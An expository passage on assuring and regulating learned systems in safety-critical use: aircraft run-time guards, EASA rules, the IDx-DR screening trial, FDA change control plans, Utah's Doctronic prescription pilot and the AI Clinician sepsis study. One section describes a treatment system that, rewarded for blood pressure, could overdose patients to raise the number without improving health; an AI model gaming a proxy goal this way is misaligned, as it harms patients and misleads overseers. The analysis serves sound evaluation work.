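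One partial solution is to attach a second network that draws the images. In one set of checks in the 2026 contest, this network is given a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and it draws a vehicle ahead at that distance. Researchers can then check whether the first network estimates the distance correctly for every image the second can draw from inputs within a given range. The two best programs proved 8 of these properties and found counterexamples to 12. However, such a proof is only as good as the drawings. The drawing network also learned from examples, and it may never produce the unusual scene that causes a crash.

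The ACAS Xu proofs show which advisory a network gives for certain inputs, but they don't show that the inputs are correct or that following the advisory avoids a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with a separate analysis of how the aircraft move to check whether the advisory avoids a collision.

### Guarding a network that nobody can verify

With a run-time guard, engineers have to verify only the guard and a simpler back-up controller, not the network, however many weights it has. The network controls the vehicle as long as the back-up could still keep it safe, and the guard hands control to the back-up just before it could no longer do so.

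Suppose that an unmanned aircraft is flying at a constant 50 metres per second (v) straight towards the edge of its permitted airspace. The back-up is a strong turn of 3 degrees, or 0.0524 radians, per second (ω). During the turn the aircraft moves another v/ω = 955 metres towards the edge before it is flying parallel to it. If the guard checks once a second (Δt), the network could take the aircraft 50 metres closer before the next check. The guard should therefore leave the network in control only while the distance d to the edge satisfies

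d > vΔt + v/ω = 50 + 955 = 1,005 metres.

If the position might be wrong by 30 metres and the turn might start two seconds late, the limit rises to 1,135 metres. This reasoning holds even if the network does the worst thing possible.

The guard depends on measuring d correctly. If it uses the same sensors as the network, one fault can give both wrong readings. It also needs a back-up action that is always safe, which is easier to find for a fixed boundary than in traffic. Turning away from one aircraft may lead towards another, and a car that stops suddenly on a freeway creates a new danger.

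With a cautious limit, the guard will keep taking over when nothing is wrong, and operators will be tempted to loosen the limit or turn the guard off. Uber, for example, delayed its emergency braking for fear of false alarms, and it had switched off the Volvo system that could have served as a guard.

A guard also needs a specification, but it can sometimes work with a cruder one. In Tempe, a guard that tracked any solid object moving towards the car's path, without classifying it, would have kept Herzberg's past positions and might have braked in time, though it might also have braked for a drifting plastic bag. For other tasks, a crude rule is not enough. A guard that makes a car obey the law on school buses, for example, has to recognise a stop arm.

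A designer could also combine proofs with guards by using the ACAS Xu networks in regions where the checks succeeded and keeping parts of the original table for regions where the checks failed, provided those parts fit in the aircraft's memory.

### What European aviation rules ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has guidance for learned components and has proposed rules that are not yet in force. The guidance centres on what EASA calls a W-shaped process. In ordinary aviation software, engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests, which makes a V. A learned component needs a second V. Developers first have to show that their data cover the intended operating domain and that the trained model meets its requirements on data kept back from training. They then install the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again there, where rounding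 differences could show up. Formal proof can supply part of this evidence but doesn't replace the work on the data.

EASA's guidance of March 2024 covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, and offers no route to approval for a system that goes on learning in flight. Developers can issue updates, but they have to verify each new version. For networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, repeating the proofs would be a minor burden, since 186 checks of up to 116 seconds each take six hours at most. A system that kept learning would need new proofs during the flight, after every change to its weights.

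In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) says it covers supervised learning, the method that produced the ACAS Xu networks, and unsupervised learning, which uses data without right answers attached. The proposal addresses two levels of autonomy. At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 it works with one and may make decisions automatically under human oversight. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the general framework to particular fields of aviation.

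The European Union's AI Act adds little direct pressure. It leaves most of its requirements for civil aviation to the industry's own rules, and its duties for high-risk safety components in products do not apply until August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

In June 2026 EASA extended its guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3, which it calls advanced automation. Developers can finish reinforcement learning in a simulator and then freeze the result, so the system need not learn in flight. Level 3 is the larger step because it includes operations in which the person responsible is far away or absent. An unmanned aircraft that follows ACAS Xu's advice with nobody ready to intervene would fall under Level 3, but the November 2025 proposal only goes up to Level 2.

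## Eye screening and prescription renewal without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a learning system that detects diabetic retinopathy without a clinician reading the image. The disease damages the retina, affects about a third of people with diabetes and can cause blindness. The FDA had the results of a clinical trial before it let clinics use the system, which its maker now sells as LumineticsCore. In 2026 Utah began a bolder experiment, in which a chatbot called Doctronic renews prescriptions and doctors are to check less of its work over time. Utah is collecting most of its evidence from patients who are already using the service.

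### A trial with pass marks set in advance

Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. The researchers trained clinic staff to photograph each participant's eyes, and IDx-DR decided from the photographs whether the person had more than mild disease. Certified photographers also took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a scan of the centre of the retina, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these to establish the right answer. They found more than mild disease in 198 participants.

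The researchers set the pass marks before seeing any results. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, had to exceed 85%, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears, had to exceed 82.5%. IDx-DR reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. It could read the photographs of 96.1% of participants and gave no result for the rest.

The specificity result is solid, since its 95% interval runs from 88.3% to 92.7%. The interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a little below the pass mark. The trial compared IDx-DR with the best available grading, which is a stricter test than a comparison with a busy eye doctor. But it doesn't show how many of the same patients such a doctor would have missed.

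What these rates mean for a clinic depends on how common the disease is there. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients with readable photographs have more than mild retinopathy:

| | Have the disease | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR refers them to a specialist | 87 | 84 | 171 |
| IDx-DR clears them | 13 | 816 | 829 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The chance that a flagged patient really has the disease is

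(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)) = 0.0872 / (0.0872 + 0.0837) = 51%.

At the trial's prevalence of 23.8%, about 75% of the patients flagged by the same software would have the disease. A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist, who will discover the mistake. The 13 missed patients are the more serious problem, because nobody looks at their photographs again. IDx-DR therefore has full autonomy when it clears a patient, but its decision to flag one is only advisory.

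Medical societies recommend a yearly eye examination for people with diabetes, so a missed patient should get another chance. If each year's result were independent, only 1.6% of people with the disease would be missed twice. But a frozen system gives the same answer to the same photograph, so it may well miss disease in the same eye again unless it has become more obvious.

### Liability and performance in use

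According to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, so the clinic's doctors do not bear it. The review calls this arrangement exceptional. It is sensible because a doctor who never reads the image cannot catch an error, while the maker can improve the software and spread the cost of mistakes over all its customers.

The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. The best argument for it is that many people with diabetes never see a specialist. If only half of people with diabetes saw one, a specialist who never made a mistake would find 50 of the 100 cases above, whereas IDx-DR would find 87 if everyone had a photograph taken during an ordinary appointment. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a paper on training such systems, cites a randomised trial called ACCESS, in which autonomous screening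 raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. Screening protects patients' sight only if those the system flags then go for treatment.

Accuracy in use is harder to measure than attendance. To count missed cases, somebody has to re-examine patients whom the system has cleared, and the system is meant to make that examination unnecessary. The same paper describes this as a drawback of moving the clinician out of the decision, because the system then receives no continual feedback. Researchers can still count missed cases where people grade every photograph, as in England's national programme. They tested EyeArt, a rival system, on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes there, and it caught 95.7% of the cases that needed referral. A clinic that relies on the machine alone would have to send a random sample of cleared patients for a full examination. At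 a rate of 13 missed cases in 829, a sample of 100 would contain one or two.

### Why a frozen device gets worse without changing

The FDA authorised IDx-DR as a frozen system, so that the trial's results would still apply to the software used in clinics. But its accuracy can change when clinics replace their cameras or new staff take blurrier pictures, and the patients who come for screening may be older or have other eye diseases. If such changes lowered the specificity from 90.7% to 80%, false alarms in the clinic above would rise from 84 to 180 per thousand, even with the software unchanged. In *Science* in 2019, Boris Babic and colleagues described the resulting dilemma for regulators, who must choose between a system that becomes outdated and one that is no longer the version tested.

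For years, a company that wanted to make a significant change to its product had to apply to the FDA again. This protected patients from untested updates, but it also delayed good ones and gave companies a reason to leave known weaknesses unfixed.

### The change control plan, part by part

The FDA allows for later changes to a device through a predetermined change control plan. A company submits the plan with its original application, and the FDA authorises the device and the future changes together (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The company can then make any change the plan covers without a new application. The FDA issued the current version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*,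 a plan must include the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact.

The description of modifications sets limits on how the software may change. An entry such as "We will improve the software" is too vague to test. A usable entry for an eye-screening system might read, "We will retrain the network on more photographs from the approved camera to reduce false alarms."

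The method is the longest part. For that entry it would specify where the new photographs come from, who grades them, how the company keeps test photographs separate from training ones, and what score the new version must reach. It might require a specificity above 91% with no loss of sensitivity, both overall and among older and darker-skinned patients. It would also explain how the company tells clinics about the update and how it restores the old version if something goes wrong.

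The company uses the impact assessment to weigh the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with others. A new version might raise fewer false alarms because it flags fewer people overall, and it would then miss more disease. Two updates that are harmless alone might interfere with each other, as Waymo's new predictions interfered with an older feature for making way for buses.

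Under this plan, the company could release the retrained network as soon as it passed the tests. It could not release a version trained to detect glaucoma, another eye disease, because that would be a new medical purpose for which the FDA has seen no evidence. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance covers when a modification still requires a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding.

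A plan's tests can miss small losses of accuracy. With 198 diseased participants, the confidence interval for IDx-DR's sensitivity was more than nine points wide, so an update that lowered sensitivity from 87% to 84% could easily pass a trial of the same size. Measuring sensitivity to within ±1 point takes about 4,300 people with the disease, and a company would have to screen 43,000 people to find them at 10% prevalence. It would need far fewer if it ran the old and new versions on the same stored photographs, because only the photographs on which they disagree affect the comparison. But if engineers keep choosing whichever version does best on one stored set, they will eventually choose versions that suit only that set, so the plan should also require new test photographs periodically.

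Some changes are too large to test on stored photographs. The maker of IDx-DR developed LumineticsGo, a version for a cheaper handheld camera that took one image of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. Stored photographs from the old camera could not show how well the new version worked, because the old camera had never taken such images, so the company paid for a new study at eight primary care practices in 2023. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the company's researchers registered the study publicly in advance and consulted the FDA about its design.

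### What Utah lets Doctronic do

Utah's agreement with Doctronic specifies in advance how supervision of a machine may decrease, much as a change control plan specifies how a machine may change. The state can make such agreements under a 2024 law that lets it suspend particular rules for companies testing AI, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug or change a dose. Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

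A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The software compares this with Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose. The chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. If the answers fit the guidelines, the renewal goes to a pharmacy, marked as the work of an AI. Otherwise a doctor takes over. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the price as $4 per renewal.

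The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, including common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) states that the list also excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to accept because the list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. The same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and includes thyroid tests among the results that a pharmacy database lacks.

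That gap matters more for Doctronic than for many doctors. Surescripts records which drugs a patient collected, but usually not blood test results, blood pressure or a new diagnosis of kidney disease. The office pointed out that emergency doctors, telehealth companies and pharmacists often renew prescriptions with no more information than this. It also conceded that the comparison is incomplete, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and because past records help most in managing long-term illness. It still decided not to require access to health records, since about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider and might lose access to the service. Instead, Doctronic would have to recommend that patients share their records or book a free video appointment, and note the reason if they refused.

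### How the doctors step back

The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the prescription has gone out |
| Three | All later ones | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts differ from the signed text. Becker's Hospital Review reported a quota of 250 for each class of drug, which would be much stricter, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the second phase as a 10% sample. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's April 2026 letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, matches the signed text on the first two phases.

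According to the letter, Doctronic must show consistent safety in each phase before it enters the next, so reaching 250 patients is not supposed to be enough. But the agreement lists only what Doctronic will measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, and sets no score it has to reach. Abràmoff and colleagues could have failed their trial, whereas it is unclear what result would make Doctronic fail phase one. The state can still cancel the agreement at any time and for any reason.

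Seven months after its launch, Doctronic's prescription renewal service was still in phase one, with a doctor approving every renewal, although early headlines had announced that an AI was renewing prescriptions without physicians. The service was therefore less autonomous than IDx-DR. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to full automation soon.

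### Who is liable for a bad renewal

Under the agreement, Utah won't enforce its rule against practising medicine without a licence, as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. It also won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI issued and the doctor never discussed with the patient. These concessions bind only the licensing division. An injured patient can still sue the company, which must also cover any claims against the state.

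Doctronic's public terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the state office proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals from the cap, arguing that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides by the State of Utah for the licensing board, lists clearer liability terms among the improvements to the trial. Doctronic also carries malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. So the company now seems to be in roughly the same position on liability as the maker of IDx-DR, though only after pressure from the state.

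### The first five months

Doctronic had supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's founders co-wrote the study. Treating a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still suitable.

Fierce Healthcare reported that in phase one the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommendations.

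The 91% is the better figure. Second doctors reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so their reviews could raise the score but never lower it. If they had also reviewed the other cases, they would presumably have questioned some of the AI's decisions there too. Officials told the licensing board that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, which suggests that many of the disputed cases were matters of judgement. However, the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they may have been inclined to accept the AI's suggestions, as radiologists were in the experiment on automation bias. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

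The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save doctors' time, but the tuned system would differ from the one the doctors had reviewed. The agreement allows regular updates and training on clinical outcomes, and does not require the count of 250 patients to restart after a change. An FDA-style change control plan would solve this problem.

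About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in its disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

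Quicker renewals are meant to reduce the number of people who run out of medicine. Researchers have linked failure to take prescribed drugs to around 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription. Quicker renewals don't help people who forget their pills or dislike the side effects. To credit Doctronic with preventing any of these deaths, the state would have to compare how regularly Doctronic's patients take their medicine with how regularly similar patients who don't use it take theirs.

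### The licensing board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the programme to be suspended immediately in a letter of 20 April, which 11 of its 14 members signed. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. It argued that every renewal requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

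The state refused the next day, because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the worry about phase one but not phase three, which was the letter's main subject. The state also replied that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. It did act on particular drugs. The May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. Flecainide had stayed on the list after experts reviewed it before launch. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the memorandum proposed questions about bleeding before every renewal, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and recent laboratory results on file.

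Another objection is that the FDA should have examined Doctronic's software first, as it did with IDx-DR. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as practising medicine, which the states regulate, and would not tell Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), another version of the Associated Press story, reports that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. As a result, IDx-DR, which only recommends a visit to an eye specialist, had to pass a trial with 900 participants, while Doctronic's system, which will eventually renew prescriptions on its own, began with a quota of 250 patients.

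### Could the quota reveal a rare serious error?

The arithmetic is the same as for miles driven without a crash. The table assumes that errors are independent and that the reviewing doctor recognises all of them.

| True rate of serious error | Chance of seeing one in the first 250 patients | Chance in the first 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 12% |

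Phase one would probably expose a plainly unsafe system, but it would probably miss an error that endangers one patient in a thousand. Both phases together would probably miss an error that endangers one patient in ten thousand. At a million renewals a year, that rate would mean 100 serious errors.

The 250 patients are spread over some 190 drugs, which makes the real position somewhat worse. If one patient in a hundred takes a particular blood thinner, phase one will include two or three people who take it, and a fault that affects only them may never appear. A quota for each class of drug, as Becker's Hospital Review described, would help.

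Even attentive doctors also cannot recognise every error, because they judge a renewal on the information that the AI collected. If a patient doesn't mention that her kidneys are failing, and the chatbot's questions don't bring it out, the AI and the doctor will both approve the drug, and the state will record an agreement. Only the patient's health records or a later hospital admission would reveal the mistake, so the decision on health records is more important than the exact size of the quota.

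In phase three, doctors review a monthly sample of renewals after patients have received their drugs, so the reviews help estimate the AI's error rate but don't stop errors from reaching patients. If Doctronic handled 50,000 renewals a year, a 10% sample would give doctors 5,000 to review, four times as many as in the first two phases combined, and the estimate would keep improving. But no doctor would review the other 45,000. If the AI made ten serious errors that year, a 10% sample would have a 65% chance of including at least one, and a 5% sample a 40% chance.

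Testers could find rare errors much faster by inventing patients. Suppose that one request in a thousand involves a dangerous combination of drugs and that the AI overlooks one in ten of these. The overall error rate is then 1 in 10,000, so by the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 ordinary patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. They would have the same chance with 29 invented patients who all had such combinations. As with simulated roadworks, this method only works for dangers that someone has already thought of.

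Many doctors approve a queue of renewal requests with little individual attention, and nobody has a good figure for how often doctors make serious errors when they renew prescriptions. Without one, Utah can find out whether Doctronic agrees with doctors, but not whether it is safer than they are.

### Later pilots in Utah

Utah has since set firmer conditions for some other companies. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion, which renews psychiatric medication, to reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short of those thresholds if the state measured agreement the same way.

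In October 2026 the state approved three more pilots. One is Nolla Health's app, which prescribes new treatment for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that doctors check its first 100 patients beforehand, the next 400 afterwards, and at least 10% of prescriptions from then on. Five hundred patients without a serious error would only show that the serious-error rate is below about 0.6%. That would be far too weak an assurance for blood thinners, but it is easier to defend for eight creams and gels whose usual side effects are redness and peeling. Nolla met the licensing board before its approval, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews.

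FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does, from a list of about 148 drugs that starts with the less risky ones. August AI needs regulators' written approval before it reduces the doctors' role.

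## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

Utah is judging Doctronic on patients who already use it. It would be irresponsible to start that way with a machine that chooses drug doses in intensive care, where a bad choice can kill within hours. The AI Clinician, a learning system for treating sepsis, was therefore trained and tested entirely on the records of patients whom doctors had already treated. Its developers had to estimate how patients would have fared on doses that many of them never received.

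In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids through a vein to restore blood pressure. If that fails, they add vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. More than 40% of patients who reach this stage, called septic shock, die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety. Too much fluid can also harm the organs, and doctors disagree about how to balance the two treatments. Hospital records therefore contain many different treatments for similar patients, which a learning system can compare.

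### From hospital stays to 750 states

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) started with 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of data on each patient into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as heart rate, laboratory results and age. A clustering program sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar readings, called states. This represented each patient's illness as a path from state to state that ended in survival or death.

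At each step the system could choose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. The researchers used 80% of the admissions to count how often each action in each state led to each other state. These frequencies served as a crude simulation of intensive care. The only rewards were +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

The value of taking action a in state s is then

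Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)],

where P is the chance of moving to state s′, R is any reward on arrival, and V is the value of continuing from there. The factor of 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The program starts with random doses, works out the value of every state under them, switches each state to its highest-valued action, and repeats this until nothing changes. A dose can thus earn credit for a survival that the records show only weeks later.

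The researchers tested the system on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. It recommended less fluid than the doctors had given, and vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. On the scale from −100 to +100, they estimated the value of its treatments at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9. They found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses came closest to the recommended ones. IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* reported that the system's treatments were more likely than the doctors' to keep patients alive.

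Ignoring the discount, if a share d of patients die, the average reward is 100(1 − d) − 100d = 100 − 200d. A value of 84.5 implies that about 8% would die, and including the discount would lower that figure further. In reality, 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, repeated a similar estimate, that deaths would fall from around 13% to around 5%. Komorowski and his co-authors noted that for 10 to 15 years new sepsis treatments had failed to reduce deaths. Halving deaths by adjusting the doses of two old treatments would be astonishing, so the method behind the estimate is worth examining closely.

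### Judging doses that doctors did not choose

The researchers used importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the system would have done. The weight of patient i is

wᵢ = the product, over all steps t, of π_system(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ),

where each π is the probability of choosing the action that the patient actually received. The estimated value of the system's policy is the weighted average of the patients' rewards Rᵢ:

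V = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose doctors gave a high dose to 20 of 100 patients in the same state, and the system would give it to all of them. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and the other 80 get zero. If 16 of the 20 survived, the estimated survival rate under the system is 80%. This estimate is reasonable as long as the 20 resemble the other 80.

Evaluating the system from records becomes much harder with a sequence of decisions. If doctors give the dose the system would choose half the time at each of ten steps, only one patient in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 receives the system's dose at every step. That leaves about 17 patients from 17,000 records, each with a weight of 1,024. If three of them died, the estimated death rate would be 18%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 43%, so the system might be far better or far worse than the doctors.

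Even 17 overstates the number of usable matches, because researchers should not test a policy on the records that trained it. The 20% of Boston admissions that the team held back would contain about three full matches. The larger set from other hospitals would contain 77, but the average course in the Boston data was 14.4 steps long, and at 14 steps the expected number drops from 77 to five. A patient who needs no vasopressor may match at every step, so there are more full matches than there would be if agreement were a coin toss, but the matching patients are disproportionately the healthier ones.

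To avoid weights of zero, the AI Clinician's developers treated it as if it followed its own advice only 99% of the time. This keeps every record in the calculation but adds little evidence. With two possible doses, a patient whose treatment departs from the advice once counts 1/99 as much as one whose treatment never does. Statisticians measure the evidence by the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². In the ten-step example, the 99% rule raises the effective sample size only from about 17 to about 20.

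This happens with real records too. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) reported that for one sepsis policy, a cohort of 3,855 patients had an effective size of "only a few dozen". It concluded that learning from records is more reliable for refining what doctors already do than for discovering new treatments. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper. The review *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) also recommended that researchers check the effective sample size before trusting such estimates.

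### Why giving no drugs beat the doctors

The developers had also scored a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. They argued that the evaluation leaves out a patient's death if the system would have treated the patient differently, whereas the doctors' score includes every death. A system could therefore score well by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest cases.

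Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, because the weighting discards anyone who received a drug. They added that the AI Clinician doesn't have this bias, since it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. The first point is correct, but it also means that the method can rank a plainly dangerous policy above ordinary care. The second shows that the AI Clinician is not simply withholding drugs, but not that the patients whose treatment matched its advice were as sick as the rest.

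The finding about matching doses has the same weakness. A patient who received far more fluid than the system advised may have died because she was sicker, not because of the extra fluid. The developers also acknowledged that their graph averaged each patient's differences over time. Someone who received a litre more than advised and later a litre less would count as a perfect match.

### What the records leave out

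Importance weighting assumes that patients in the same state are alike. Suppose that 200 patients have identical records, but doctors at the bedside can see that 100 of them are getting worse and give a vasopressor only to those 100. Suppose also that the drug cuts the death rate among the worsening patients from 50% to 40%, while 10% of the stable patients die without it. In the records, 40% of the patients who received the drug died, compared with 10% of those who did not. A learning system would estimate that the drug raises the death rate and would withhold it, and ten more of the worsening patients would die.

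More records would only increase the system's confidence in this mistake. Gottesman and colleagues warned that the problem is worse for a sequence of decisions than for a single one, because each treatment affects the choice of later ones. The developers guarded against it mainly by including many variables, but no database records everything a doctor notices.

Sparse data cause a different error, which is worst among the sickest patients. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises Jeter's argument that common treatments for these patients have reliably poor results, while rare ones can look good by chance. If 60% of patients in a given state die whatever the dose, and doctors have tried each of 20 unusual doses on ten patients, there is about a two in three chance that at least one dose will show three deaths or fewer. A program that picks the dose with the best results will then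 recommend one that is no better than the others.

The developers tried to prevent this by leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. In their reply, they reported that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less, so the action's apparent advantage there could easily depend on a small number of patients.

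Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. One patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period while their system advised no treatment. This is alarming, but it is weak evidence about the AI Clinician itself. As Komorowski and his co-authors objected, the critics had used a different model and far fewer patients, and one patient proves little. Jeter's criticism of the four-hour steps is more convincing. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on a vasopressor within a single step, so the averaged record may show normal pressure and make the drug look unnecessary.

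### Choosing what to reward

Gottesman and colleagues warned that a system treating sepsis might overdose patients with vasopressors and cause long-term harm if it were rewarded only for reaching a blood pressure target. Blood pressure seems a sensible proxy goal because it changes within minutes and patients with healthy pressure tend to be recovering.

A measurement can be a good sign of health until someone tries to change it. Blood pressure usually rises because a patient is getting better, but a vasopressor can raise it while the infection gets worse. The harder a system searches for the surest way to raise blood pressure, the more likely it is to find treatments that raise it without making the patient healthier. In Wiener's bottle factory, higher production stopped meaning higher profit in the same way.

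Doctors can make this mistake too. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that experienced clinicians often warn junior ones against merely making the numbers look good. They cited trials suggesting that treatments aimed at better blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can reduce survival. For this reason, they rewarded survival at 90 days. Jeter and colleagues objected that a system with no short-term reward never learns how the drugs affect blood pressure.

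A reward close to what patients want usually arrives late and carries little information about each decision. The AI Clinician received one result per patient for about 14 decisions, so it needed data from many patients to learn which decisions mattered. Ninety-day survival is also only a proxy for what patients want, since the reward is +100 whether a survivor walks home or needs dialysis for life. For the 128 other hospitals, the developers had only survival to discharge, which counts a patient who dies at home the next day as a success.

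The estimated value of a policy is a proxy as well. The developers built 500 models and kept the one with the best cautious estimate, which favours models that were lucky on the test patients. Testing the chosen model on other hospitals' records corrects for most of that luck, but not for a bias that affects both sets of records, such as the loss of the sickest patients from the data.

Designers can instead reward several things at once. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, proposed a reward that combines causes of death with indicators from treatment guidelines. A person or a program then has to set the weight of each part.

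### The 2025 study of vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) addressed a much narrower question. Doctors usually start with norepinephrine and may add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. For each hour, the system decided only whether to start vasopressin. It learned from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, and the researchers tested it on 10,217 patients at 227 others.

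The system would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, while doctors started it in 31%. In hours when the doctors' decision agreed with the system's, the odds of death were 19% lower, with a 95% interval from 9% to 27%. If following the system's advice caused the whole difference, it would save roughly five or six of every hundred such patients.

This is better evidence than the 2018 study, because the choice is simpler and the result was similar in three outside databases. But exact agreement was still rare. Among patients for whom both the system and the doctors chose vasopressin, only 14% received it in the hour the system recommended.

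The reward combined survival with blood pressure, blood lactate, an organ failure score and the dose of norepinephrine. Vasopressin lets doctors use less norepinephrine, so starting it earns part of the reward almost automatically, whether or not the patient is better off. This may help explain why the system recommended it so often. The results were no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave every part of the reward equal weight, or when they used two-hour steps.

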